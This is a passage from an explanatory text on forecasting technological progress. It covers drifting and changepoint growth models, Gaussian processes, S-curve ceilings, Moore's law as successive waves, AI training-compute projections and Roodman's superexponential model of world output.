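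### The forecast widens with the cube of the horizon

In the opening example, ten years of data gave a growth rate of 0.432 with a standard deviation of 0.043, and the ten-year forecast had a variance of 0.409. Suppose the rate starts drifting now, with yearly shocks of 0.05, and every other variance stays the same. A shock at the end of the first year affects the nine years that follow, a shock at the end of the second affects eight, and so on. The extra variance is

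0.05² × (9² + 8² + ... + 1²) = 0.0025 × 285 = 0.7125.

The total variance is now 1.12, and the 95% interval widens from 21–262-fold to about 9–597-fold. At long horizons, the extra variance grows roughly with the cube of the number of years, while the variance from an unknown constant rate grows with the square.

| Years ahead | Interval with a constant rate | Interval with a drifting rate |
|---|---|---|
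| 1 | 1.1 to 2.1 | 1.1 to 2.1 |
| 5 | 4.0 to 19 | 3.4 to 22 |
| 10 | 21 to 262 | 9 to 597 |
| 20 | 660 to 47,000 | 28 to 1.1 million |

The median is still 75-fold, but the chance of a 15-fold improvement or less rises from 0.6% to about 6%. The interval now includes the possibility that engineers use up the easy improvements and the technology ends the decade only 15 times better.

The interval is still too narrow if the rate was already drifting during the ten years of data. Older observations would then be weaker evidence about the current rate, whose standard deviation would be 0.094 instead of 0.043. The forecast would also depend on the order of the fast and slow years. If growth was 0.45 in every year, the interval runs from about 6-fold to 1,230-fold.

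The prior on the size of the rate shocks matters most here, and a short series cannot correct a bad choice. If the rate were constant, yearly shocks alone would give the difference in average growth between the first and second five years of a decade a standard deviation of 0.095. With rate shocks of 0.05, the standard deviation would be 0.13. A single decade provides only one such difference, which can barely distinguish between the two cases, yet the choice between them moves the top of the 20-year interval from 47,000-fold to 1.1 million-fold. In Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, longer histories reduced the errors about as much as constant rates would imply, which supports a small value at the horizons they tested.

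### Breaks in the trend

In a changepoint model, the growth rate stays constant for years and then changes abruptly. This suits cases such as the market for AI chips, where the computing power sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and, Epoch AI reports, about 2.5-fold a year from 2024. Epoch AI also sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of chips.

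The forecaster needs priors for how often breaks happen and how large they are. Suppose she gives each year a 5% chance of a break and draws the change in the rate from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.22. The average squared change per year is then the same as in the drifting model, 0.05 × 0.22² ≈ 0.05², and so is the extra variance after ten years. But the forecast has a different shape. The drifting model spreads the uncertainty evenly over all possible futures, whereas here there is a 63% chance that no relevant break occurs and the original interval of 21–262-fold applies. The remaining 37% includes some very large departures in both directions.

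Changepoint models are slow to detect new breaks. Suppose the growth of the imaginary technology falls from 0.43 to 0.20 a year, and the forecaster compares two possibilities, a break at that date or no break. Her 5% prior probability of a break rises to 6% after one slow year, 19% after three and 43% after five. Even then she has only five years of data on the new rate. With a higher prior, she would detect this break sooner but would also have more false alarms.

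### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a prior over whole curves. It consists of a mean function, which is the curve the forecaster expects before seeing any data, and a kernel, which gives the covariance between the series at any two dates. Any set of points on the curve then has a joint normal distribution, and the posterior follows from the same algebra as in the opening example. In fact, the opening example is a Gaussian process. Its mean function is 0.35t, and its kernel is

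k(t, s) = 0.15² min(t, s) + 0.10² ts.

The first term represents shocks that accumulate, and the second represents an unknown but constant growth rate.

Many applications use a smoother kernel instead,

k(t, s) = A² exp{−(t − s)² / 2L²},

where A is the typical distance from the mean function and L is the number of years over which the series stays similar to itself. This can follow almost any bend in past data. Its long-range forecasts, however, come almost entirely from the prior. With L at three years, the correlation between today's departure from the mean function and the departure in ten years is exp(−100/18), or 0.4%. The forecast therefore returns to the mean function whatever the data looked like. If the mean function is a rising line, the technology goes back to that line, as in the fixed trend model. If it is flat, as in some software by default, the forecast has the technology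 losing its gains. A good fit to the past tells a forecaster very little about whether she chose the right mean function and kernel for the next twenty years.

### Sharing information between technologies and products

The hierarchical prior for the new plastic let technologies share information about growth rates. The same approach can use the histories of dozens of technologies together to estimate how much growth rates drift, or how often they change abruptly. The forecaster then needs a prior for how much the amount of drift, or the frequency of abrupt changes, varies between technologies.

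Successive versions of one product form a natural group. DSHR's Blog (2013) found that, in one shop in April 2013, the cheapest new 4-terabyte drive cost 6.7 cents per gigabyte, while a 3-terabyte drive cost 4.3 cents. New generations usually start out more expensive and then get cheaper. Older ones have to get cheaper too because buyers can choose the newer product, as *Moore's Law and the Semiconductor Industry* notes for chips. So the price of any one drive contains information about all the others.

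Harville and Yashchin (2007), in *Cost (or Price) Forecasting in the Face of Technological Advance*, built a Bayesian model around this connection. It relates the past, present and future costs of hard drives with different capacities and rotation speeds, and includes a version of Moore's law with random variation. They chose a prior that kept the mathematics manageable, but still had to simulate the posterior for future costs, which they did with Gibbs sampling. A Gibbs sampler draws one group of unknowns at a time, given the data and the current values of all the others. Here, for example, it might draw the common rate of price decline given the cost differences between versions, then the differences given the rate, then the future costs given both. After many rounds, the draws follow the joint posterior, and the spread of the simulated future costs gives the forecast interval.

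Harville and Yashchin tested the model retrospectively on five years of quarterly costs. It compared well with benchmark forecasts at longer horizons and less well at shorter ones. This is plausible because the latest price is hard to improve on as a forecast for the next quarter, while the common trend matters more later on. But the longer horizons can be only a few years in a five-year dataset, and the paper predates the slower price declines that began in 2009, so the test does not show how well the model would have forecast them. Kuo, Lee and colleagues, in *Bayes Inference for Technological Substitution Data with Data-based Transformation*, used Gibbs sampling to model a related problem, the replacement of one technology by another. Their sampler also estimates the correlation between one period's disturbance and the next, which Farmer and Lafond had to fix at a single value for all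 technologies.

### Steps and waits

The best product on the market often stays the same for years and then gives way to a much better one, but all the models so far treat progress within a year as roughly continuous. The step-and-wait model in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) describes these jumps directly. It uses separate gamma distributions, which allow only positive values, for the size of each improvement and the time until the next one.

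The model is hierarchical: each technology has its own typical step and its own typical wait, drawn from distributions that all technologies share. If we leave out the explanatory variables, the formula for the expected next step simplifies to

(w × m₀ + n × J) / (w + n).

Here n is the number of steps the technology has made so far, J is their average size, and m₀ is the group average, the typical step across technologies. The weight w is the number of the technology's own steps that the group average counts for. For a new technology, n is zero and the estimate is the group average. Sood and colleagues estimated w and the other shared quantities by maximum likelihood and then treated them as known. A fully Bayesian version would give these quantities priors and carry their uncertainty into the forecast, which could matter with only 25 technologies.

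The technologies range from light bulbs and car batteries to disks, displays and printers. In the five-year test that Tsai and colleagues reviewed, the median error on the log scale without explanatory variables was 0.20 for step and wait, 0.27 for a logistic S-curve and 0.45 for exponential growth. A forecast of no change had a median error of 0.24, lower than every smooth curve. Adding variables such as the year of introduction and the number of competing technologies reduced the step-and-wait error to 0.13 and the exponential error to 0.30.

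The poor result for exponential growth partly reflects the design of the test. Sood and colleagues recorded the best commercial product each year, so their series contain long flat stretches, and a five-year test often ends before the next improvement. Over twenty years, a forecast of no change would do badly for most of these technologies. Their results on pooling information across technologies are probably more useful for long-range forecasting. The smooth curves generally produced worse forecasts when they fitted them to each technology separately than when they pooled the information.

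Allowing for steps changes the forecast for AI chips. Their performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year from the start of 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A local linear trend fitted to these quarterly data would estimate a sharp rise in the growth rate and extrapolate the higher rate. A step-and-wait model would treat the same data as one wait followed by one step, and its long-run growth rate would depend on how often such steps arrive. Three years of data cover too few chip generations to determine which model is better.

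### Combining hardware with spending

A forecast of training computation can separate what developers spend on a run from how much computation each dollar buys:

ln(computation) = ln(spending) + ln(computation per dollar).

According to Epoch AI's dashboard, training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying this by the 1.49-fold growth in chip performance per dollar gives 5.2-fold growth in training computation, close to the measured 5-fold, although the two estimates cover different periods. Over the longer period since 2010, Epoch AI estimates that training computation has grown 4.4-fold a year and attributes most of that growth to spending. To separate out the effect of spending, a forecaster needs data on individual runs. A company's total budget is a poor substitute because final training runs account for a minority of research computing costs, according to a headline in Epoch AI's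 *Our latest work*.

The median forecast just adds the two growth rates, but the interval depends on how the two quantities move together:

variance of the sum = σ_S² + σ_P² + 2ρσ_Sσ_P,

where σ_S and σ_P are the standard deviations of the two log forecasts and ρ is their correlation. As an invented example, let σ_S be 1.0 and σ_P be 0.4 over five years. If spending and price-performance are independent, the 95% interval extends a factor of 8 above and below the median. With a correlation of 0.5 the factor is 12, and with −0.5 it is 5.5.

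The correlation ρ could be positive or negative. Cheaper computation makes large training runs more attractive, and a boom in AI pays for better chips, so spending and performance per dollar could rise together. But strong demand also lets chip makers charge more, and a developer who wants a fixed amount of computation must spend more when chips improve slowly. In Epoch AI's quarterly data, total spending on AI chips rose about sevenfold between the first quarter of 2023 and the second quarter of 2024, when performance per dollar was almost flat. Over the next year and a half, spending rose another 2.2-fold, while performance per dollar improved quickly. This looks like a negative correlation, but it covers a single change of chip generation and includes all buyers. A forecaster should therefore give ρ a prior as well.

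Spending is also the part more likely to slow down. The capital spending of five large technology companies was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The leading AI developers have been able to grow faster than the whole market because others held most of the computing capacity. Epoch AI argues that once these developers hold a large share of it, their growth will depend much more directly on total chip production. If growth in spending per run fell from 3.5-fold to 1.5-fold a year, training computation would grow 2.2-fold a year even if chips kept improving at the same pace.

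## Can early data show where growth will level off?

No technology can improve exponentially forever. A product runs out of customers, and a transistor cannot shrink without limit. The usual model of such growth is the S-curve, which rises almost exponentially, slows and levels off at a ceiling. Data from a technology's early years contain very little information about that ceiling, so it is hard for forecasters to estimate it by fitting an S-curve to them.

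### Why the early years look alike

The most common S-curve is the logistic curve,

y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))).

Here L is the ceiling, k is the log growth rate at the start, and t₀ is the midpoint, when the technology reaches half its ceiling. The midpoint is also the inflection point, where yearly gains start to shrink. The log growth rate is k(1 − y/L), so a technology grows at 99% of its initial rate when it is at 1% of its ceiling, and at 50% of its initial rate when it reaches the midpoint.

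Long before the midpoint, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so we can ignore the 1. This gives

y(t) ≈ L e^(k(t − t₀)), or ln y(t) ≈ (ln L − kt₀) + kt.

On a logarithmic chart, this early growth is a straight line. Its slope gives the growth rate k and its height at t = 0 gives ln L − kt₀, so the data determine only this combination of the ceiling L and the midpoint t₀. If the ceiling is ten times higher, ln L rises by 2.303, and the line stays the same if the midpoint is 2.303/k years later. At a log growth rate of 0.43 per year, that is 5.4 years. Biologists use the same approximation for populations far below the number their environment can support, as in *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021).

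Only the small error in this approximation carries information about the ceiling. On the log scale, the logistic curve falls short of the exponential by −ln(1 − y/L), which is 0.01 at 1% of the ceiling, 0.11 at a tenth and 0.69 at half. The imaginary technology from the first section has yearly shocks of 0.15, so one ordinary shock can hide the whole effect of a ceiling at ten times today's level. At a growth rate of 0.43 per year, the technology would then go from a tenth of the ceiling to half of it in only ln 9/0.43, or 5.1 years.

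### How little the prior moves

Suppose the imaginary technology has grown by exactly 0.43 in each of the last ten years. The forecaster assumes a logistic curve, has a flat prior over k, and gives equal probability to four possible ceilings. Each ceiling implies that growth should have slowed over the decade, so a steady record is at least slight evidence against it. If we set the likelihood of this record at 1 for a ceiling 1,000 times today's level, it is almost exactly 1 for 100 times, 0.97 for 10 times and 0.35 for twice.

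| Ceiling, relative to today | Prior | Posterior | Level in ten years, without further shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 25% | 11% | 2-fold |
| 10 times | 25% | 29% | 9-fold |
| 100 times | 25% | 30% | 43-fold |
| 1,000 times | 25% | 30% | 69-fold |

The record is evidence against a ceiling at twice today's level, because growth would already have halved under that ceiling. It barely changes the relative probabilities of the other three ceilings, although their ten-year forecasts range from 9-fold to 69-fold growth. The ceiling matters less over shorter periods. The five-year forecasts for ceilings of 100 and 1,000 times today's level are 8.0-fold and 8.5-fold growth.

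Even when a technology has reached the midpoint of its growth curve, it can be hard to tell that growth will level off. With these shocks, a typical ten-year record ending at the midpoint would favour a model with the correct ceiling over one with no ceiling by only about two to one.

### The assumption inside the logistic curve

With perfect measurements, three readings would be enough to calculate k, L and t₀. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, show that this depends on having chosen the right formula. They write growth as

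y′ = k × H(y) × y,

where the damping function H starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the ceiling. For the logistic curve, H = 1 − y/L, so growth begins to slow from the very start, and in principle a forecaster could measure the slowdown early. They then consider H = min(1, 2 − 2y/L), which stays at 1 until the technology reaches half its ceiling. Up to that point growth is exactly exponential, and even infinitely many perfect readings would fit every higher ceiling equally well. In statistical terms, the ceiling is unidentifiable.

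A forecaster who chooses the logistic curve for convenience can get a precise ceiling that comes from the formula, not the data. This matters in practice because early customers often differ from later ones. Sandberg and colleagues simulated epidemics in which 10% of the population differed from the rest in immunity and incubation period. Two different sets of values produced the same case numbers for 18 days and then very different epidemics.

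Later observations help, but waiting for them defeats the main purpose of an early estimate. Sandberg and colleagues, drawing on work on a biological growth model, report that early data are sensitive to the growth rate and hardly at all to the ceiling, and that this reverses after the inflection point. When they repeatedly fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic as it progressed, the estimated inflection point stayed close to the date of each forecast until the epidemic reached its actual inflection point.

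Even after growth passes the inflection point, a forecaster cannot determine the ceiling without knowing the shape of the curve. The logistic curve has its inflection point at half the ceiling, while the Gompertz curve, another common S-curve, has it at 37% of the ceiling. If growth starts to slow at a level of 100, the ceiling is 200 on a logistic curve and about 270 on a Gompertz curve. Sandberg and colleagues also draw S-curves that are identical up to the inflection point and then approach different ceilings.

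### Ceilings that came too soon

S-curve forecasts have often predicted the end of growth too early. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Others kept predicting an imminent peak as production rose, even though the amount of oil is finite and the data are fairly good. Sandberg and colleagues also cite a July 2020 paper that forecast a worldwide total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections. By September 2021, the actual total was at least ten times that.

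Theodore Modis, a physicist who has fitted S-curves for decades, agrees that fitted ceilings tend to be too low. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007), he writes that every fitting program tends to flatten the curve as early and as low as its constraints allow, and that noisy data make this worse. One likely reason is that a few years of slow growth at the end of the record, even if they occur by chance, look like the approach to a ceiling and produce a definite low estimate, while a few fast years only suggest that the ceiling is much higher.

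Modis is more optimistic about the size of the error. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Debecker and Modis, 1994) tabulates the uncertainties from some 35,000 fits to simulated data. If the data cover half of the curve and each reading is accurate to about 10%, the estimated ceiling should be within 20% of the true one at 95% confidence. This looks much better than the two-to-one evidence above because the simulations assume easier conditions. The fitting method treats the errors in different years as independent, whereas the imaginary technology's shocks accumulate. The simulated data also came from S-curves, so the tables leave out the chance that the real curve has another shape. Finally, a forecaster can't tell whether the data cover half of the curve without already knowing the ceiling.

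To correct for the low ceilings, Modis makes several fits with different weights on the data and keeps the highest ceiling that seems reasonable. A Bayesian would instead put the preference for higher ceilings into the prior. Modis's forecast for American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low ten years later, which he considers within the expected error. In 2007 he also suggested that Microsoft's market niche might be about half full, and favoured a forecast in which its revenue would peak and then decline. Its revenue has since grown severalfold. Modis had made an exception for a change so large that Microsoft would become a different "species", but it is hard to tell in advance when such an exception applies.

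### When the ceiling is known

Forecasts are much easier when one technology replaces another, because the new technology's share of the market cannot exceed 100%. If the share F follows a logistic curve, the logarithm of the odds, ln(F/(1 − F)), rises in a straight line over time. Colour televisions made up 0.05% of American sets in 1956 and 9.7% in 1966, and a line through those two points puts the 50% mark in early 1970. Colour televisions passed it between 1972 and 1973, so a forecast based on data from when nine in ten sets were still black and white was only about two years early.

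Kuo and colleagues, whose sampler for technological substitution appeared in the previous section, used these data in their 1997 study. In one version of their model, y is the odds F/(1 − F), and

(y^λ − 1)/λ = a + bt + noise.

When λ is close to zero, the left side becomes ln y and the model is the logistic curve. Other values of λ change the curve's shape, and three more versions of the model start from different S-curves, including the Gompertz. Kuo and colleagues used flat or very broad priors, so their posterior depends almost entirely on the data and the fixed ceiling.

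The forecasts for each year from 1966 to 1985 used only the data up to the year before. All 20 outcomes fell inside the 95% intervals in all four versions of the model. In three of the four versions, the Bayesian forecasts had a smaller mean squared error than forecasts that treated the maximum-likelihood estimates as exact. They did better in all four versions on a second dataset, the spread of electronic telephone exchanges from 1967 to 1984.

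The telephone data also show the value of estimating the curve's shape instead of fixing it in advance. A standard S-curve has λ = 0, but the 95% credible interval for telephones ran from 0.35 to 0.57. The interval for televisions included zero. However, the forecasts covered only one year ahead, and noise was strongly correlated from one year to the next (an estimated 0.90 for televisions), so last year's error was a strong guide to this year's. The study is therefore better evidence for short-range Bayesian forecasts with a known ceiling than for decade-long ones.

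### Where a prior for the ceiling can come from

For most technologies, the forecaster has to find information about the ceiling outside the series. For a new product, she can start from the number of possible buyers. The Bass model, which Petropoulos and colleagues describe as a major reference in the field, includes this number directly. If N people have adopted the product so far and m people eventually will, adoptions per year are

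(p + qN/m)(m − N) = pm + (q − p)N − qN²/m.

The parameter p represents people who adopt on their own, and q represents those who imitate others. While N is much smaller than m, the last term is negligible, so early sales determine only pm and q − p. A market survey can supply a prior for m, and the sales data then determine p. But the size of the market may change, and Petropoulos and colleagues describe a later version of the model in which it grows as knowledge of the product spreads.

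A hierarchical model could also draw on comparable technologies, treating the new technology's ceiling as a draw from the distribution of their ceilings, as it did for growth rates. The ceiling is known only for technologies that have levelled off. Those still growing provide a lower bound, and leaving them out would make the prior on the ceiling too low.

Sandberg and colleagues note that, without outside information, a standard prior for a quantity of unknown scale puts the best guess for the ceiling at twice the current level. That prior gives a 10% probability that the ceiling is more than ten times the current level. They regard many estimates made before the inflection point as lower bounds, because the true ceiling has often been far higher than estimated.

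They also ran a small Bayesian experiment to test how much outside knowledge helps. The true curve was logistic with k = 1 and a ceiling of L = 1. They took five noisy readings before the midpoint, used flat priors, and repeated the exercise 500 times. The average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when k was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. These averages are less impressive than they look, because the prior for L ran from 0 to 2 and so already had its mean at the true value. The estimates also varied more when k was known, with a standard deviation of 0.19 against 0.14. Knowing k removed most of the bias towards low ceilings, but a typical estimate seems to have been no closer to the truth.

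### S-curves against neural networks

*Beyond S-curves* (Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues, 2022) tested S-curves on the number of papers uploaded each month to the online repository arXiv in 148 research fields. It compared them with ARIMA, a standard statistical model based on recent values and shocks, and with a recurrent neural network, which learns patterns from many series at once. None of the three methods used a prior. Each method received the first third of a series, then the first two-thirds, and each time forecast the next three years.

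Across all 148 fields, the S-curve's median error was 36%, slightly better than ARIMA's 38%. Its mean error was 985%, against 50% for ARIMA, because a few of its forecasts predicted a huge burst of growth that never came. When a series had been flat, the fitting procedure could place the start of an exponential rise just after the last reading without making the fit any worse. So a fitted S-curve can also overestimate future growth if growth has not yet begun.

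The neural network could be scored only on the fields left out of its training:

| Method | Mean error, first third | Median error, first third | Mean error, first two-thirds | Median error, first two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve | 5,876% | 43% | 35% | 23% |
| ARIMA | 60% | 52% | 50% | 27% |
| Neural network | 43% | 32% | 39% | 25% |

Glavackij and colleagues recommend ARIMA or the neural network over S-curves. Their results support this for young fields, but on the longer records the S-curve had the lowest percentage errors. The comparison is also biased towards the network, which trained on the complete series of other fields, including months after the forecast's start date, and so could learn how uploads to the whole repository would grow. The test set contained at most about 15 fields, and paper counts measure research activity, not performance. The network's advantage on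 short records is still plausible because it pools information across series, and pooling also improved the forecasts of Sood and colleagues.

### Moore's law as a chain of S-curves

A technology can also pass one ceiling after another. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, studied the densest chip Fairchild or Intel made each year from 1959 to 2013. They counted transistors per square millimetre because chips had also grown larger, and a larger chip can hold more transistors of the same size.

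Burg and Ausubel fitted three curves by maximum likelihood: an exponential with one change of rate, a sum of two logistic curves ("waves"), and a sum of six. They compared the fits by AICc, a score for accuracy with a penalty for extra parameters, where lower is better. The exponential scored −26, the two waves −40 and the six waves −46. In the six-wave fit, density typically grew about tenfold in roughly six years and then hardly at all for at least three. They link the waves to new technologies, such as the silicon gate around 1971 and deep-ultraviolet lithography in the 1990s.

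A simple calculation shows how such waves add up to exponential growth. Suppose each wave has a ceiling R times higher than the one before and arrives D years later. Waiting D years then replaces every wave in the sum with one R times larger, so the total is multiplied by R. The long-run log growth rate is

(ln R)/D,

provided that each wave grows faster than this while it lasts. The fitted ceilings of the first and fifth waves in Burg and Ausubel are about 4.5 powers of ten apart, and their midpoints are 33 years apart. This gives a rate of about 0.32 a year, close to the 0.35 of Moore's law.

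A forecaster who fitted a single logistic curve in the mid-1970s, as the second wave levelled off, would have put the ceiling near 350 transistors per square millimetre. By the end of the fifth wave, density was more than a thousand times higher than that. Her estimate might have been quite accurate for the technology of the time, but she could not have used it to predict the limits of the next technology.

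The evidence for exactly six waves is weaker than it appears from the scores. Burg and Ausubel found that density stayed above or below the exponential for years at a time, but a random walk with drift would do the same, and they did not include one in the comparison. Choosing the best chip each year also creates flat stretches, as in the data for the step-and-wait model. A series can therefore look like a chain of S-curves even if progress has no regular waves.

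Burg and Ausubel also fit one large S-curve through the midpoints of the six waves, which suggests that density will level off after one or possibly two more. They rightly call this step speculative, since six points do little to constrain the curve's ceiling, midpoint and growth rate. The fit also has the same difficulty as any other early S-curve, but with whole waves as its data points. A forecaster can instead put a prior on the number of remaining waves. If each tenfold wave has an 80% chance of being followed by another, the chance of at least three more is 51%. With a 50% chance each time, it falls to 12.5%.

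Physics can help set a latest date for the end of the trend. According to Burg and Ausubel, the known limits on integrated circuits lie many orders of magnitude beyond current manufacturing, though they think heat and cost may matter at least as much. If the physical limit is 10,000 times today's density, exponential growth at a rate of 0.32 per year would reach it in about 29 years, so a forecast that continues the trend for 40 years must be wrong. An error of a factor of ten in the limit would move that date by only seven years. But heat or cost could end the trend much sooner, without any sign in the density of earlier chips.

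## Does the long history of economic growth point to an explosion?

Most records of a single technology cover a few decades, too short a period to include a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters studying how far technology can transform a whole economy have therefore turned to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Economic historians have estimated it for the past 12,000 years and, more speculatively, for the past million. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) uses a compiled series in which world product took about 6,000 years to double after 10,000 BCE. Its latest doubling, from 2000 to 2019, took 19 years.

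Superexponential growth has a rate that rises over time, so it curves upwards on a logarithmic chart. The conventional view, as Roodman describes it, is that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less during this century. But if a superexponential curve is fitted to the long historical record and extrapolated, output becomes infinite within decades.

### From faster growth to infinity

Under exponential growth, output y follows dy/dt = sy, and the growth rate s never changes. The simplest superexponential equation lets the growth rate rise with the level of output:

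dy/dt = s y^(1+B).

The growth rate is now s y^B, where the exponent B measures the scale effect. If B is zero, growth is exponential, and if B is positive, a larger economy grows faster.

Economists have reason to expect a positive scale effect because any number of farmers can use a plough's design at once, even though only one can use the plough itself. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), an essay that accompanies the paper, gives the example of an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Doubling the first three inputs doubles output, since it amounts to adding a second copy of the economy. Doubling technology as well quadruples output. If the economy then reinvests the same share of this larger output, every input triples in the next generation and output rises ninefold.

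To see where the equation leads, consider y^(−B), which shrinks as output grows. Its rate of change is

−B y^(−B−1) × s y^(1+B) = −sB.

If output y grows at the rate s y^B, then y^(−B) falls by sB every year. It reaches zero after y₀^(−B)/(sB) years, where y₀ is today's output, and output is then infinite. This date is the finite-time singularity. Since today's growth rate is g = s y₀^B, the singularity is 1/(Bg) years away. With B at 0.5, an economy now growing by 1% a year would reach it in 200 years, and AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* gives about the same figure.

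Doubling times show the same thing. Each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^B, so it shortens the next doubling by a factor of 2^(−B). For B = 0.55, Roodman's estimate, the factor is 0.68. After the 19-year doubling that ended in 2019, the next would take 13 years, then 9, then 6, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into

19 × 0.68 / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 40 years,

which puts the singularity at around 2060.

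### The forecast for 13 November 2026

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted this equation to 24 estimates of world population covering 2,000 years. Their curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. They did not expect this to happen. Their discussion section suggests that social, biological or ecological limits would keep population within bounds (Rocha, 2026, *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's “doomsday” equation*). They also called for halving the birth rate, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), and it has since fallen by slightly more than half.

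The date has now passed, but the curve predicted population well for about three decades. In the 1970s and 1980s it was more accurate than most demographers' forecasts, as Último Segundo's *Estudo de 1960 previu o fim do mundo em 13 de novembro* (2026) recounts, and population fell behind it only around 1993. The population growth rate had peaked long before that, in the early 1960s according to Último Segundo, or in 1968, at 2.1% a year, according to Roodman's essay. Roodman adds that the rate has since halved.

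The delay occurred because population grew faster than von Foerster's curve in the 1960s and built up a lead that the slowdown took until the 1990s to erase. His fitted B was close to 1, so the growth rate on the curve was roughly one divided by the number of years left before it reached infinity, which gives 1.7% in 1968 and 2.9% in 1993. Once the lead was gone, population quickly fell far behind. By 2019 the curve had reached about 23 billion people, while the world had 7.6 billion. A forecaster who compared only population levels with the curve would have noticed the break a generation late.

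The demographer Dean Spears, whom Último Segundo cites, thinks the model was wrong about what caused the boom. Population grew quickly because better health care and nutrition meant that fewer people died, especially children. Death rates could not keep falling at that pace, and the average number of children per woman also fell, from about five in the early 1950s to about 2.5 by 2015–2020. The equation assumed that a larger and more productive population would keep growing faster, and nothing in the 24 estimates indicated that this would change.

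### Roodman's model

Roodman studied output because he considers it a better indicator of the capacity to innovate than population. Output growth has also slowed less than population growth. He wrote the paper in 2020, using data that end in 2019, and posted it on arXiv in May 2026.

He multiplied estimates of population by estimates of income per person. For 10,000 BCE, 4 million people at a subsistence income of $400 a year in 1990 prices gives a total of $1.6 billion. For 2019 the total is $73.6 trillion. His preferred series has 36 estimates, the first two 5,000 years apart and the most recent about ten years apart. Because older figures are less reliable, he gives the oldest a third as much weight as the newest.

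As in a random walk with drift, Roodman built the shocks into the growth process:

dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY)dt + σ√(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW.

Over a short time dt, output changes for three reasons. Reinvestment adds sY^(1+B), as in the smooth equation. Depreciation removes a small share, since the estimate of δ is slightly negative. The last term adds a random shock dW, scaled to be larger in larger economies. A shock also affects all later growth, because a smaller economy grows more slowly. An early plague could therefore delay an industrial revolution by centuries.

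Replacing Y with X = Y^(−B) turns this into an equation with a known solution, which financial economists also use. Roodman could then calculate the probability of each observation given the one before it, however many years separate them. He estimated the parameters by maximum likelihood, without a prior, so his results are estimates with standard errors, not a posterior.

The estimated scale effect is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Starting from output in 2019, the median year of explosion is 2047, with a standard error of 8 years, and the probability that output never becomes infinite is about 10⁻⁶⁹. The date depends on which data he included:

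| Data | Scale effect B | Median year of explosion |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| From 1 million BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 10,000 BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| From 10,000 BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 |

Roodman mildly prefers the last row because it leaves out the time before language, when ideas spread differently, and reduces the influence of short-term economic cycles. But its 95% range extends only 16 years either side of 2047, so it excludes the 2073 he gets from yearly data for the same period.

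A prior on B would hardly change the result. A sceptic whose prior is centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.25, would have a posterior mean of 0.53, because her prior has a precision of only 16, against 413 for the data. Her prior probability that this is the right equation would matter much more.

### Why the fitted date is earlier than 2060

The doubling arithmetic used the same scale effect but gave 2060 because it started from a lower growth rate. Roodman's fitted values of s and B imply a log growth rate of 0.071 a year for an economy as large as the world's in 2019, but the average from 2000 to 2019 was 0.037. In his model, future growth depends only on the current level of output, so recent slow growth counts as bad luck and the forecast starts at the higher rate. From that starting rate, output reaches infinity in 2044 without random shocks, and including the shocks moves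 the median date to 2047.

If the smooth equation starts from the 2019 growth rate alone, 2.9%, the projected singularity moves to 2082. A state-space model with a drifting growth rate would also start from a rate closer to recent growth and give a later date.

### How well does the model fit?

If the model is right, each reading should be equally likely to fall at any percentile of the distribution predicted for it, and one reading's percentile should be unrelated to the next. Roodman tested both predictions. The percentiles are consistent with an even spread (p = 0.49), though he warns that this may only reflect the small sample. However, they fail the test of independence (p = 0.007). Output was higher than predicted in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and the percentiles fall steadily from 1960.

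He also ran a hindcast, testing the model against one reading at a time. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the model's predictions, output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th, and the four readings since 1990 were at low percentiles. So the model underestimated growth during the industrial revolution and overestimated it in recent decades.

The ancient data are reconstructions, and Roodman assigns them an uncertainty of 100% in 10,000 BCE and 75% in the year 1. For most dates before 1500, he inferred income from population, so the two are not independent evidence. In a comment on the forum post *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, he conceded that with such bad data, "fancy math" may give no more insight than verbal debate. He still defended modeling the errors explicitly, since without such a model one can claim that any curve fits. Errors in the early figures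 seem to affect the projected explosion date only slightly. When he scaled the whole series up or down, with the largest changes in the earliest years, the median date moved to 2043 or 2050.

Recent data matter more. With the series cut off in 2000, the median year of explosion was 2031, and adding the next 19 years of data moved it to 2047. Other fits have given dates that have already passed. AI Impacts found that growth between about 1300 and 1950 pointed to a singularity in the late twentieth century. But newer estimates are not always later. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2000) had already estimated 2052, give or take ten years, for both population and output.

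The clearest evidence against the equation is that doubling times have stopped shrinking. In Roodman's data, world product doubled in 15 years from 1962 to 1977, in 23 years from 1977 to 2000, and in 19 years after that. If each doubling had taken 0.68 times as long as the one before, the last would have taken 7 years. Growth in the richest economies has been steady for even longer. American output per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820.

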